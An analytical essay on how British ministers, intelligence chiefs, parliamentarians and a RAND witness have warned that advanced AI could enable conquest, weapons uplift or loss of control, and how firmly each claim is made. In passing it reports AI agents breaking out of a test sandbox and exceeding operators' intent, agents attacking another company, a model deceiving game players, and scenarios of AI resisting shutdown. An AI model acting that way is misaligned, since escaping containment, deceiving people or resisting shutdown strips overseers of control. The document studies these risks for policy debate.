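# Government and parliamentary warnings that advanced AI could enable conquest or mass destruction, and how they are assessed

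## What counts as a warning, and what the key words mean

Ministers, intelligence chiefs and legislators have warned that artificial intelligence could let one state overpower others, help a few people kill on a huge scale, shut down a country's essential services, or escape human control. In November 2023 the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where it and the other countries attending signed a declaration warning of "substantial risks" from deliberate misuse and from failures of control. The tone had sharpened by 30 November 2026, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" where it could start to cause significant harm, as LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reported.

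How much weight to give a statement like that depends on what the speaker means by a few words that have no settled meaning, which danger they have in mind, whom they speak for, and how firmly they make the claim.

### AI, AGI and superintelligence

In 2023 the House of Lords Library, the research service for peers, found no single agreed definition of AI, the broadest of these terms. Its working definition was computer systems that can do tasks normally requiring human intelligence.

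"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change every few months. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, used the term throughout his statement to Parliament of 7 September 2026, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). He did not define it, but he described the models as increasingly able to act autonomously, use digital tools and finish long, complex tasks after a person has set them going. That description is good enough for most purposes, because anyone can identify the products he meant.

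Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is harder to define. People usually mean AI that matches or exceeds humans at most intellectual work, but they draw the line in different places. OpenAI defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *dont say i didnt warn you*, a Substack essay by thomaster, reports that Google DeepMind grades systems by generality, performance and autonomy. A graded scale has no single point at which AGI arrives, so the two companies could agree on what a model can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

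In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, the Conservative peer Viscount Camrose complained that governments, companies and researchers use "AGI" to mean "a huge variety of different things" (Parallel Parliament, 2026, which republishes Hansard, the official record of debates). He asked for a common international definition and argued that without one, regulation would always lag behind capability. Lord Leong, replying for the government, did not supply one. Two weeks later, Narayan wrote in a written answer of "considerable debate and uncertainty" around AGI, but insisted that the government must take the possibility of AGI seriously (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

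Peers and ministers kept using the word anyway. On 3 February, Lord Ranger of Northwood spoke of "artificial general intelligence—the singularity" as if they were one thing (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The singularity usually means a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow, which goes well beyond matching an office worker. Leong had told peers in January that some experts believe AGI could arrive by 2030. In February, when asked about superintelligence, he used the same date for a different claim, saying that some experts believe AI could "exceed human capabilities" by 2030.

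Superintelligence means AI well beyond the best humans in nearly every field. The House of Lords Library's briefing for the January debate called it a hypothetical future AI that could outcompete humans in all cognitive tasks. Legislators who want to prohibit it need a definition a court could apply, and theirs is different again. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, the bill defines artificial superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise, circumvent or render ineffective the human authorities responsible.

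That definition does not mention intelligence, which is sensible because harm is easier to regulate. But it might cover a narrow hacking system that could paralyse a ministry, while it would exclude a brilliant scientific system with no power over anybody. It also makes "superintelligence is dangerous" true by definition, so the bill's wording is not a reason to believe that claim. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* uses a different test, which adds the power to "upend international stability". A third definition from the same organisation appears in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, an opinion piece by its head, Miotti, which describes "swarms of fully autonomous AI systems" that can outcompete humanity and that no human can control.

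### Four claims that travel together

Speeches on this subject often run separate claims together. In a single sentence arguing for the kill-switch amendment, Sobel moved from cyberattacks on infrastructure to a superintelligence beyond human control to harm that "could rival a nuclear strike". The warnings include at least four separate claims, and a listener can accept one and reject the rest.

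One is that a hostile state gains a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to defeat or coerce all its rivals with acceptable losses. If a country could use AI to disable a neighbour's air defences at will, it could demand the neighbour's surrender and expect to get it. That would be conquest even if no troops crossed the border. The AI in this example does exactly what its owner wants. Camrose touched on the idea in January when he quoted, "somewhat unwillingly", Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will become ruler of the world. He himself concluded only that some countries and organisations have stronger incentives to be fast than to be safe.

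Another danger is that a small group gains the means of mass destruction, meaning harm on the scale of nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapons. For example, a cult with one half-trained biologist might use a model to produce a pathogen that he could not have made without it. Ministers describe this danger as AI's potential to "help users develop chemical and biological weapons". Analysts call the help "uplift", meaning the increase in a person's or group's chance of success that AI gives over what they could do without it. If a model only repeats what the biologist would have found in a library anyway, the uplift is close to zero, even if the conversation looks alarming.

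Another claim is that attackers could disable essential services such as power, hospitals, payments and water. The attackers may be a state or a criminal gang, and the harm can be societal in scale even if few people die. Burnham gave a small real example in November 2026, an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions whose speed and nature, he said, pointed to the use of AI tools. The government took some services offline as a precaution, and benefit payments continued. The authorities had not yet worked out who was responsible, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The incident is an example of this kind of attack, but the disruption was far smaller than a nationwide loss of essential services.

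The last claim is that the AI system itself becomes the danger, with no hostile person needed. This is usually called loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system. The Lords Library explains that it can happen passively, when people stop supervising decisions that are too fast or too opaque for them, or actively, when a system works to undermine supervision. Narayan described a minor case in September in which an AI agent, a model left to carry out a task by itself, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and broke out of an isolated test environment. He added that this and similar incidents all arose in testing or development, and that existing security practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. Speakers who fear something much worse usually cite recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system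 builds a more capable one with little or no human involvement.

These claims interact. A government afraid of losing a race may take less care over safety, and a state can attack a power grid as easily as a gang can. But evidence for one claim is often no evidence for another. A model's speed at finding software flaws is some evidence about the risk to hospitals, but very little about whether an amateur could culture a virus. The claims can also support opposite policies, since fear of a rival's decisive advantage is a reason to build faster and fear of losing control is a reason to slow down. When peers called for an international moratorium on superintelligence in January 2026, a minister answered that Britain would best protect itself by leading in the development and use of AI (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*). The two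 sides were partly worried about different dangers, which is easy to miss if the dangers are treated as one.

### Who is speaking, and for whom

Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened the January debate by calling superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity. He then asked the government to recognise publicly that it poses an extinction threat, which implies that the government had not already done so. Leong's reply did not do so either. A newspaper could therefore have accurately reported that day that Parliament was told AI could wipe out humanity, but not that the government said so.

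A written ministerial statement is about as close as any document comes to a settled government position. Ministers use these statements to put government business on the official record, according to UK Parliament's *Written statements*. Narayan's September statement went to both Houses. Under the Ministerial Code, the rules of conduct for ministers, the most important policy announcements should go to Parliament first when it is in session. If the government had adopted Fairfax's view, a written statement is one place it might appear.

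Ministers' answers to questions also commit the government, unlike the questions themselves, which members sometimes use to put a claim on the record. In November 2025 Baroness Eaton asked whether the government had assessed the risk that superintelligent AI poses to national security. The reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), described the work of the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, but did not give a clear yes or no. Narayan's answer of January 2026 repeats several of its phrases almost word for word. Both appear to follow a standing departmental line, so the second should probably not count as a fresh judgement.

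A prime minister giving evidence to a committee also speaks for the government, though he may be quoting someone else. Burnham read parts of a letter from AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the MPs who chair the specialist committees. The directors wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. In 10 Downing Street's press release, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham says without expressing any uncertainty that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". The two statements came out within a day or so of each other, and Burnham's could easily be quoted as though it were the scientists' view.

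A backbench speech gives one member's view, and outside groups sometimes help prepare it. Fairfax thanked ControlAI for its support in preparing his speech, and Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick credited the group's briefings. Both peers and Lord Goldsmith cited the same open letter on extinction risk, so treating their speeches as three independent warnings would count that letter three times.

Private members' bills come from members who are not ministers. Most fail, as Brown (2023) notes in *Private Members’ Bill on Artificial Intelligence Introduced in House of Lords*, and sponsors often use them to draw attention to a concern. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support Sobel's bill, but the government refused, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The bill is good evidence of what those members think. Similarly, the Artificial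 Superintelligence Ban Act that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in the US Congress is good evidence of its sponsors' views, and it has only their authority until Congress votes for it.

Headlines distort witness testimony more easily than other forms of warning. A committee invites researchers, officials or company executives to answer questions, and they speak for themselves or for employers who may have something to sell. The committee may later adopt what it heard. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended a new AI bill in 2026, so that became the committee's view, though not the government's.

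Some of the most quoted warnings were not addressed to Parliament. In his annual threat update of October 2025, Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, spoke of "potential future risks" from AI systems that may evade human control, and added that he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios. Fairfax kept the words "potential future" in his formal question to the Lords but left them out of his speech.

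### Possibility, probability and forecast

Most official warnings say what AI "could" do. Narayan wrote that if AI capabilities advance faster than the means of controlling them, this "could pose a significant risk" to public safety and national security. That is a claim about what is possible under a certain condition. To support it, a speaker needs a believable series of steps leading to the harm, none of which anyone has shown to be impossible. The case is much stronger if someone has demonstrated some of the steps. Almost nothing that happens afterwards can refute the claim, which I suspect is part of its appeal to ministers.

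A bare possibility can still be a good reason to prepare when the harm would be grave. McCallum made this argument when he said it would be "reckless to ignore" the potential for harm. But a finance ministry can't decide how much to spend from a bare possibility, because "could" covers both a one-in-two chance and a one-in-a-billion chance.

Some warnings give a probability. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in September 2026 that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. A number like this should rest on past frequencies, on a model whose parts others can check, or on the forecaster's record with similar questions. Human extinction has no past frequency, so Hubinger's figure is best read as an informed insider's degree of belief. He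 did specify a period. Fairfax told the Lords that Anthropic's chief executive puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%, but gave no period, so it is unclear whether the estimate covers ten years or a thousand.

Verbal probabilities are harder to interpret. In an exchange on Westminster Brief, a minister told the Lords that AISI considered continued growth in AI capabilities "almost certain", which is a strong claim about capabilities but doesn't address harm. AISI's November letter uses "believe", "highly uncertain" and "could" in a single sentence, which readers can't convert into a percentage.

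A forecast with a date requires the most from the speaker, who must define the event well enough that people will agree whether it has happened, set a deadline, and give some trend or model connecting the two. Because such a forecast can turn out wrong, it is more useful than a statement that something "could" happen, if the forecaster has a decent record. But without an agreed definition of AGI, nobody will be able to say in 2030 whether those who expected it by then were right.

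People can also mistake other kinds of statement for forecasts. In February, Leong told the Lords that *some* experts believe AI *could* exceed human capabilities by 2030. Baroness Berger then thanked him for saying that superintelligence "is expected to emerge" within a couple of years. He had not said that, and he did not correct her. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency, has said that Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure in the next two years, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. This is advice about readiness rather than a prediction, so two years without such an attack would not show that the advice was bad.

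## What British ministers, intelligence chiefs and parliamentarians have said

In early 2025, the British government's warnings about AI were mainly about people misusing it. That February, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", and he renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His examples were state-sponsored hackers who use AI to write malicious code, fraudsters who stole $25 million by posing as bank officials on a video call, and people who use AI to plan violence. He said the institute's scientists were studying whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or commit cyberattacks, and that they also wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control.

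Kyle gave that last item more weight in a letter about the institute the same year. He cited an international report on AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, though he admitted that the full extent of those risks was still unknown. Ministers had therefore already raised both dangers publicly when the head of MI5 spoke about loss of control that October.

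### MI5's warning and the first replies

In his threat update on 16 October 2025, Sir Ken McCallum warned of future danger from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control", words that parliamentarians later quoted. He named no hostile state, group or person in that passage, because the danger he described comes from the AI system itself. A peer then asked the Home Office what assessment it had made of his remarks and what it was doing about threats from autonomous AI. Lord Hanson of Flint, a Home Office minister, answered on 5 November that AI's "misuse or loss of control poses serious risks", according to the text republished by Parallel Parliament.

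Hanson presented this as McCallum's own view. But the peer had asked only about autonomous systems, and Hanson put misuse alongside them. He also used the present tense for a danger that McCallum had called potential. The rest of his answer lists things the government was doing, such as testing advanced models for harmful capabilities, investing in secure AI for defence and signing an agreement with the United States. He described no scenario and gave no estimate of likelihood. Anyone who wanted to know whether the Home Office agreed with MI5 would have learned that it took the subject seriously, and not much more. (Hanson also called the institute by its old name, nine months after Kyle had changed it.)

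MPs debated the subject on 10 December in Westminster Hall, a secondary chamber where they do not vote. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened the debate, said he was addressing how AI could directly harm or kill people, through "autonomous weapons, cyber-attacks, biological threats or escaping human control", according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament (2025). He asked for an AI bill and perhaps a Commons committee on AI.

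Mohamed told the House about a real case of misuse that Anthropic had disclosed the month before. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's Claude model to spy on about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work of breaking in by itself. Mohamed's evidence that AI could cause extinction was much less direct. He quoted eminent scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the risk above 50%, and described systems that had deceived people in experiments. One was Cicero, which Meta trained to play the board game Diplomacy and which misled the other players. Diplomacy rewards players for breaking promises at the right moment, so Cicero's behaviour is weaker evidence than Mohamed suggested of what an AI system would do without that reward.

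Most of the MPs who followed him talked about chatbots and children's mental health, deepfakes, biased data or novelists' copyright. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, doubted that the harms they described were new and argued that AI makes old ones quicker and easier. Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, called it "naive at best and dangerous at worst" to think that hostile states would observe international protocols on AI. He worried that they would deploy AI systems without regard for the norms Britain wants to uphold, and concluded that Britain must develop its own capabilities quickly. He did not name a country or describe an attack.

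Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, replied mostly by describing the government's plans for growth and regulation. He said AISI's tests had helped companies make their models safer in "cyber-tasks and biological weapon development", both areas of misuse. He did not mention extinction or loss of control, which had taken up much of Mohamed's speech.

### The Lords in January 2026

Before peers debated MI5's warning on 8 January, the House of Lords Library told them that experts had found theoretical routes to loss of control, but that the likelihood and impact were uncertain. Some peers were more certain. Lord Fairfax said of superintelligent systems that "they simply would not allow us to pull the plug out", and recommended the film *Ex Machina*, which depicts such a scenario. He thought Britain had about five years to act, and Baroness Cass feared it had less (debate republished by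 Parallel Parliament, 2026). Fairfax wanted the government to prevent the development of superintelligence on British soil and to champion an international ban.

Baroness Kidron, an independent crossbench peer, argued that humans could lose control of AI even without superintelligence. The Ministry of Defence had just awarded Palantir, an American software company, a £240 million contract to support "critical operational decision-making". She argued that a state that cannot inspect such systems, or stop using them, has lost some of its sovereignty even if they work exactly as designed. "AI will not evade human control because it suddenly becomes clever," she said, but because people have built systems in which nobody is responsible or able to step in. Kidron could point to a signed contract, but her argument concerns a much smaller harm than human extinction, and evidence for it does little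 to support Fairfax's.

Lord Leong, replying for the government, said that McCallum's warning was about responsibility, not "panic or science fiction scenarios". He told peers that AI might advance quickly and that the government was preparing for this because the effects on the country and its security could be "transformative", a word that could mean good or bad effects.

Six days later Narayan answered a more specific question about whether the government had defined a threshold of dangerous capability in frontier AI, including for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that would trigger government action. One such threshold might be a model's ability to guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent. Narayan replied, according to the text at Parallel Parliament, that his department "does not set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in risk domains owned by other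 departments". The Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence manage those risks between them.

So Parliament did not find out whether any of those four departments had set a threshold. The departments may have thresholds and keep them secret, perhaps for good reasons. But if ministers warn that AI could help someone build a biological weapon and will not say what finding would make them act, outsiders cannot tell how close the government thinks the danger is.

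### The moratorium debate

On 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked the government whether it would propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Parallel Parliament (2026) republishes the debate, which comes closer to a claim about conquest than any of the other texts.

Hunt quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on individuals who might make biological weapons capable of killing millions. He also quoted a December 2025 AISI report, which said that in a worst case unintended behaviour could lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". He saw a strong motive for the major powers to use AI to gain "decisive military advantage", but thought this would be self-defeating, because a country that hurried AI into its armed forces could lose control of its own weapons and infrastructure. He concluded that no country had an interest in the race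 and that a treaty was therefore possible, and he offered the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent.

The Liberal Democrat Lord Strasburger listed the most threats. He said a small group might use superintelligence to make everyone else politically powerless, and a state or company might lock in a repressive global regime for generations. Superhuman hacking might be used to seize control of power grids and financial systems, and an AI system with its own goals might threaten people with a pathogen. Citing expert reviews that he did not name, he put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 5% to 20%, and said that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation. The comparison is unpersuasive because engineers can measure the risk of a crash from decades of accident records, whereas his estimate for AI rests on opinions about something that has never happened.

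Lord Markham, a Conservative, argued against halting the development of superintelligence. If it is as powerful as people say, he reasoned, then this is "probably a winner-takes-all world". He feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda might develop it first while a one-sided moratorium held the West back. North Korea built nuclear weapons even though they need huge plants that other countries can observe. Superintelligent AI, he said, needs "much more limited resource" and is easier to hide.

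Markham gave no evidence for that last premise, on which most of the argument depends. Lord Goldsmith had assumed nearly the opposite three weeks earlier. He told peers that the most advanced AI depends on state-of-the-art chips, that few machines exist to make them, and that companies install them in massive data centres. He said governments could monitor the supply and perhaps require emergency shutdown mechanisms. If Goldsmith was right about the hardware, al-Qaeda has no realistic prospect of building superintelligence, and even North Korea would struggle. Markham's fear would then apply mainly to a large and rich state, or to somebody who steals a finished system.

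Other peers doubted that a moratorium could work. Lord Tarassenko thought it could not be enforced, and Lord Patel preferred regulation in cooperation with other countries. Baroness Neville-Jones would have liked one but expected the United States to block it while Donald Trump was president.

Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister who replied, did not address the idea of a winner who takes all. She said that one of AISI's priorities was to track capabilities that would help AI to "evade human control", and that a £15 million programme was funding research on keeping AI systems reliable. Narayan had not mentioned the danger of losing human control in his December reply, so her answer was at least a change of tone. According to Westminster Brief, a minister had made a similar promise to the Lords three days earlier, to "remain vigilant and prepare for new AI risks".

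### The September statement and the October speech

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table. On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about an incident in which AI agents run by OpenAI had attacked the company Hugging Face. In the letter, which Parliament published, she asked whether developers had to report such incidents and whether AI companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

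Narayan made his written statement three days later. Most of it concerns AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself that went beyond what their operators intended. He named no hostile state or group, and mentioned people who attack with AI only as the reason for spending on cyber defence. His evidence was the incidents themselves, whereas earlier ministers who talked about loss of control had only laboratory research and expert opinion to cite.

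Narayan wrote that existing good practice would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, and later that the organisations affected had all met their own countries' cyber-security standards. These statements are compatible because the good practice was for the people running the agents, not for the organisations affected. A company can therefore follow every rule that applies to it and still depend on the care taken by an AI laboratory on another continent, which is a better argument for regulating developers than any Narayan made directly.

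Narayan did not propose to do so. The government had committed £115 million to a programme on AI biosecurity and another to build a team that can respond to incidents involving AI agents. He said he would consider stronger protections through the existing cyber-security framework, a forthcoming statutory code of practice or technical guidance. He did not say whether voluntary commitments were sufficient.

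Burnham was similarly brief in the Commons on 9 September, when Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Burnham agreed that AI "poses risks to our national security" and added that it might also help keep the country safer, LBC reported. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote to Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD to ask for a treaty on the safe development of superintelligence, which he distinguished from a ban on innovation.

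In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan (2026) spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence". In January he had written that there was considerable uncertainty about whether even AGI would arrive. He probably meant the phrase as rhetoric, since he did not point to any system that surpasses people in nearly every field. Still, such language from a minister makes it harder for officials to explain afterwards that superintelligence is hypothetical.

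His main argument was about the state's ability to enforce its own rules. He said Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories before 1833, but they achieved little until it created an inspectorate, at first with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He presented AISI, with its hundred or more technical experts, as a similar institution for AI. But the factory inspectors had legal powers, while AISI, as Tarassenko had pointed out in January, relies on voluntary agreements with the companies whose models it tests. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", which went further than his reply the previous December, when he declined to speculate about legislation.

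He also said that the public had heard "extraordinary predictions" from AI companies and their employees, and that the government took such warnings extremely seriously. This leaves open whether ministers think the predictions are right.

### The AISI letter and the Manchester Compact

The most serious official warning was a letter to Burnham from AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, dated 29 November. He read from it to the Liaison Committee the next day, and his office published it that afternoon.

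The directors point out that AI companies already use their own systems to build the next ones. Because this trend is accelerating, AI that improves itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", they wrote, as quoted in The Straits Times. If AI then improves faster than the methods for supervising it, people may be unable to oversee or control it. The directors do not expect present methods to close this gap by default. They wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence these will be adequate for "substantially more capable systems".

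The hardest step to establish is the move from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them, because a laboratory could hand over nearly all its programming and still need people to choose experiments and judge the results. The point about safety techniques is also easy to overstate. Nobody has shown that they will work on much stronger systems, but that is different from showing that they will fail. The difference may not matter much when deciding whether to build such a system, since a regulator would not approve a bridge just because nobody had proved it would collapse.

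De Zoete and Burnikell also said that signs of recursive self-improvement may become available only once the process has begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays a report by Politico. If that is right, a government that waits for clear evidence will act too late. But the directors also can't offer clear evidence now, so anyone who doubts them has little to examine. They did note that several authorities and AI companies had warned that the technology may already be crossing safety thresholds.

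Reports of Burnham's evidence include figures about hacking as well as the warning about self-improvement. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* says that his comments rested on AISI research into cyber tasks, which found that the length of task AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months and, by February, in under five months. It also says that the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. These figures are good reasons to worry about cyberattacks and show that AI is improving quickly at one kind of work, but they are very weak evidence about whether it can run its own development. Reports of attacks may also have risen because victims got better at recognising AI's part in them.

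Burnham's wording varied in certainty. 10 Downing Street summarised him as saying that "it looks like we could be approaching" a moment when AI development involves little or no human input. His warning of a tipping point, quoted further down the same page, is less hedged. He told the MPs that he did not wish to be alarmist and that it was not "all doom".

He asked for an international agreement, which he called the Manchester Compact. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree on four principles, or "guardrails":

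- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good ends such as science and medicine and stays "out of the hands of bad actors".

Only the last of these mentions hostile people. The compact, as No 10 announced it, includes no limit on self-improving systems, no moratorium and no penalty. Independent checking is the most concrete of the four, because an outsider could tell whether a government had introduced it. Making AI do what people want is a research problem, and the AISI directors had just told Burnham that nobody has reliable evidence of a solution for much stronger systems. Governments can promise to pursue a solution but not to have one by a given summit.

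AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, and he created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. The Budget had put a further £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham also ordered a review of every department's cyber defences after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

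### Extinction and the Doha speech

Within two days the discussion had moved on to extinction. *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* (Lynch, 2026) reported on 2 December that Narayan had "suggested" he was worried about the possibility. This goes further than what Leong had been willing to tell Fairfax in January, and it came from a minister who attends Cabinet. But "suggested" is the reporter's word, and a minister can reasonably worry about a possibility he considers remote. The remark is evidence that Narayan does not dismiss extinction, but it is not an official estimate of the risk, and the headline is weak evidence of a change in policy.

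Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, spoke at the Doha Forum in Qatar on 5 December. She said that her agency was tracking "emerging, potentially catastrophic risks" in which rogue actors might use AI to develop chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, or to attack critical infrastructure and the cryptography that protects the global economy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *British spy chief warns of AI’s ‘catastrophic risks’ and cyber disruption ahead*. This is the plainest official British statement in the series that AI could help people towards weapons of mass destruction. (Autonomous weapons are a different matter, since a drone that picks its own target need not kill on a nuclear or biological scale.)

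Metreweli offered no case in which someone had used AI to make such a weapon. She may have evidence that she cannot publish. She said that MI6's closeness to the laboratories gave it an "unusual and privileged view", but listeners have to decide how much to trust that claim. "Tracking" a risk can mean watching a group that is trying to build a weapon, or reading research on whether such a weapon could be built.

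Metreweli also spoke of "imminent recursive self-improvement", a stronger claim than any in the quoted parts of the AISI letter. Six days earlier, the institute's directors had written that recursive self-improvement was a lot closer and that they were highly uncertain where things were heading. Metreweli asked developers to open their laboratories to testing and to keep humans involved in all key decisions. She also argued that no country could make the technology safe alone.

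### Sobel's bill

Alex Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill aims to make superintelligence illegal, which none of these ministers proposed. The bill defines the systems it would ban by what they can do to the authorities, so a developer might not know it had built one until after training. A workable ban would therefore need someone to inspect projects before then, and to stop some that would have turned out to be harmless.

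LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argued for outlawing the pursuit of superintelligence, with a regulatory regime to monitor development and AISI as the likely regulator. Such a ban depends on a company's aim, which is easier to establish when the company advertises it, but which the company can easily redescribe. In the January moratorium debate, Lord Clement-Jones listed ControlAI's wider programme, which included a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, prohibitions on dangerous capabilities, safety demonstrations before deployment and licences for advanced AI. ControlAI later drafted Sobel's bill. By July 2026, PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* was urging the new government to prepare for systems that even their creators could not reliably control.

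The bill is unlikely to pass because the government refuses to support it. Its supporters do have one strong argument, which is that Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as LabourList noted. Ministers had still not introduced such a bill in October, when Narayan said he would legislate where necessary. Pressure from Sobel's supporters might make a narrower government bill more likely, perhaps one that gives AISI legal powers to test models. A ban would be a much bigger step for ministers who also want Britain to lead in developing AI.

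### Misuse, loss of control and conquest

The table sets out the main official statements, leaving aside speeches by members who did not speak for the government or an intelligence agency.

| Date | Speaker | Where the danger comes from | How firmly stated | Response | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 Oct 2025 | McCallum, MI5 | Autonomous AI systems | "potential future risks" | Do not ignore it | Parallel Parliament |
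| 5 Nov 2025 | Hanson | Misuse and loss of control | "poses serious risks" | Test models, secure AI for defence | Parallel Parliament |
| 10 Dec 2025 | Narayan | Misuse in hacking and biology | No estimate | AISI tests, existing regulators | Parallel Parliament |
| 29 Jan 2026 | Lloyd | AI that evades control, and cyberattacks | Future impact unsure | Research, British competitiveness | Parallel Parliament |
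| 7 Sep 2026 | Narayan | AI agents exceeding their instructions | "could", if safeguards fall behind | Guidance, incident response | Narayan |
| 30 Nov 2026 | Burnham, quoting AISI | Self-improving AI | "believe, though remain highly uncertain" | G20 compact | The Straits Times |
| 5 Dec 2026 | Metreweli, MI6 | Rogue actors, and self-improving AI | "potentially catastrophic"; "imminent" | Open labs, human decisions | Los Angeles Times |

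Official emphasis moved towards loss of control, though unevenly. Kyle mentioned the danger in February 2025, at the end of a list. By September 2026 it was the main subject of a written statement, and by November the prime minister wanted to build an international agreement around it. The agent incidents of summer 2026 are probably part of the reason, because they gave ministers real events to describe. Burnham's arrival in July may be another part, but the public record does not show how much each contributed. Officials still warned about misuse, and Metreweli put it first again in December. Because MI6's job is to watch hostile people, her order of priorities may reflect her agency's role more than a change of mind in government.

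The official statements in this record contain no claim that AI could enable conquest by letting one state overpower another. They include ministers' replies in the three debates, Narayan's September statement, No 10's account of Burnham's evidence, and the reported words of McCallum and Metreweli. Kyle came closest among ministers when he spoke in Munich of risks to Britain's "sovereignty and stability", but his examples were hackers and criminals. When Leong and Lloyd talked about "strategic advantage" in January, they meant an advantage for Britain.

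The idea that a country with better AI could defeat others comes from members of the House of Lords. Markham described a race with a single winner, Hunt spoke of decisive military advantage, and Viscount Camrose quoted Vladimir Putin on ruling the world. But even they did not describe how such a country would defeat another, whether by disabling its defences, finding its submarines or threatening its power supply. Markham inferred the victory from the power he assumed superintelligence would have.

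Ministers may have said nothing about a foreign state using AI to conquer Britain because they do not believe it could happen, or because assessments of foreign military power are secret. They also have a diplomatic reason to stay silent. China and Russia are members of the G20, and they would be harder to persuade to join a compact on keeping AI under human control if ministers were telling Parliament that Chinese or Russian AI might be used to conquer Britain.

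## What the US Congress and other governments have been told

By March 2025, US senators had heard the claim, which British ministers have avoided, that AI could let one state overpower another. That month Jim Mitre, a vice-president at the American research organisation RAND, gave evidence about AGI to a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee, speaking for himself and not for RAND. He asked the senators what the government would do if a leading company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans.

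### RAND's five problems

The written version, *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), sets out five ways in which AGI might endanger the United States:

1. A "wonder weapon" might suddenly give its first owner a decisive lead. Mitre's example is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot launch one in return.
2. Military power might shift towards the states that make the best use of AGI, for instance if it changes the contest between forces that hide and forces that search for them.
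3. AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that takes people without expertise through the steps of making a dangerous weapon.
4. An AGI system might become an actor in its own right, with aims its designers never intended. In the extreme case it would resist being turned off.
5. The race for AGI might itself start a war, because governments could act on mistaken beliefs about how close a rival is to winning.

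Mitre described each item as something that might happen. He called the pace of progress towards AGI, and the shape of the world afterwards, "uncertain and hotly debated", and claimed only that AGI is plausible and that its consequences would be serious enough to plan for. He also told the senators that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, though he thought other technologies were making the practical steps easier.

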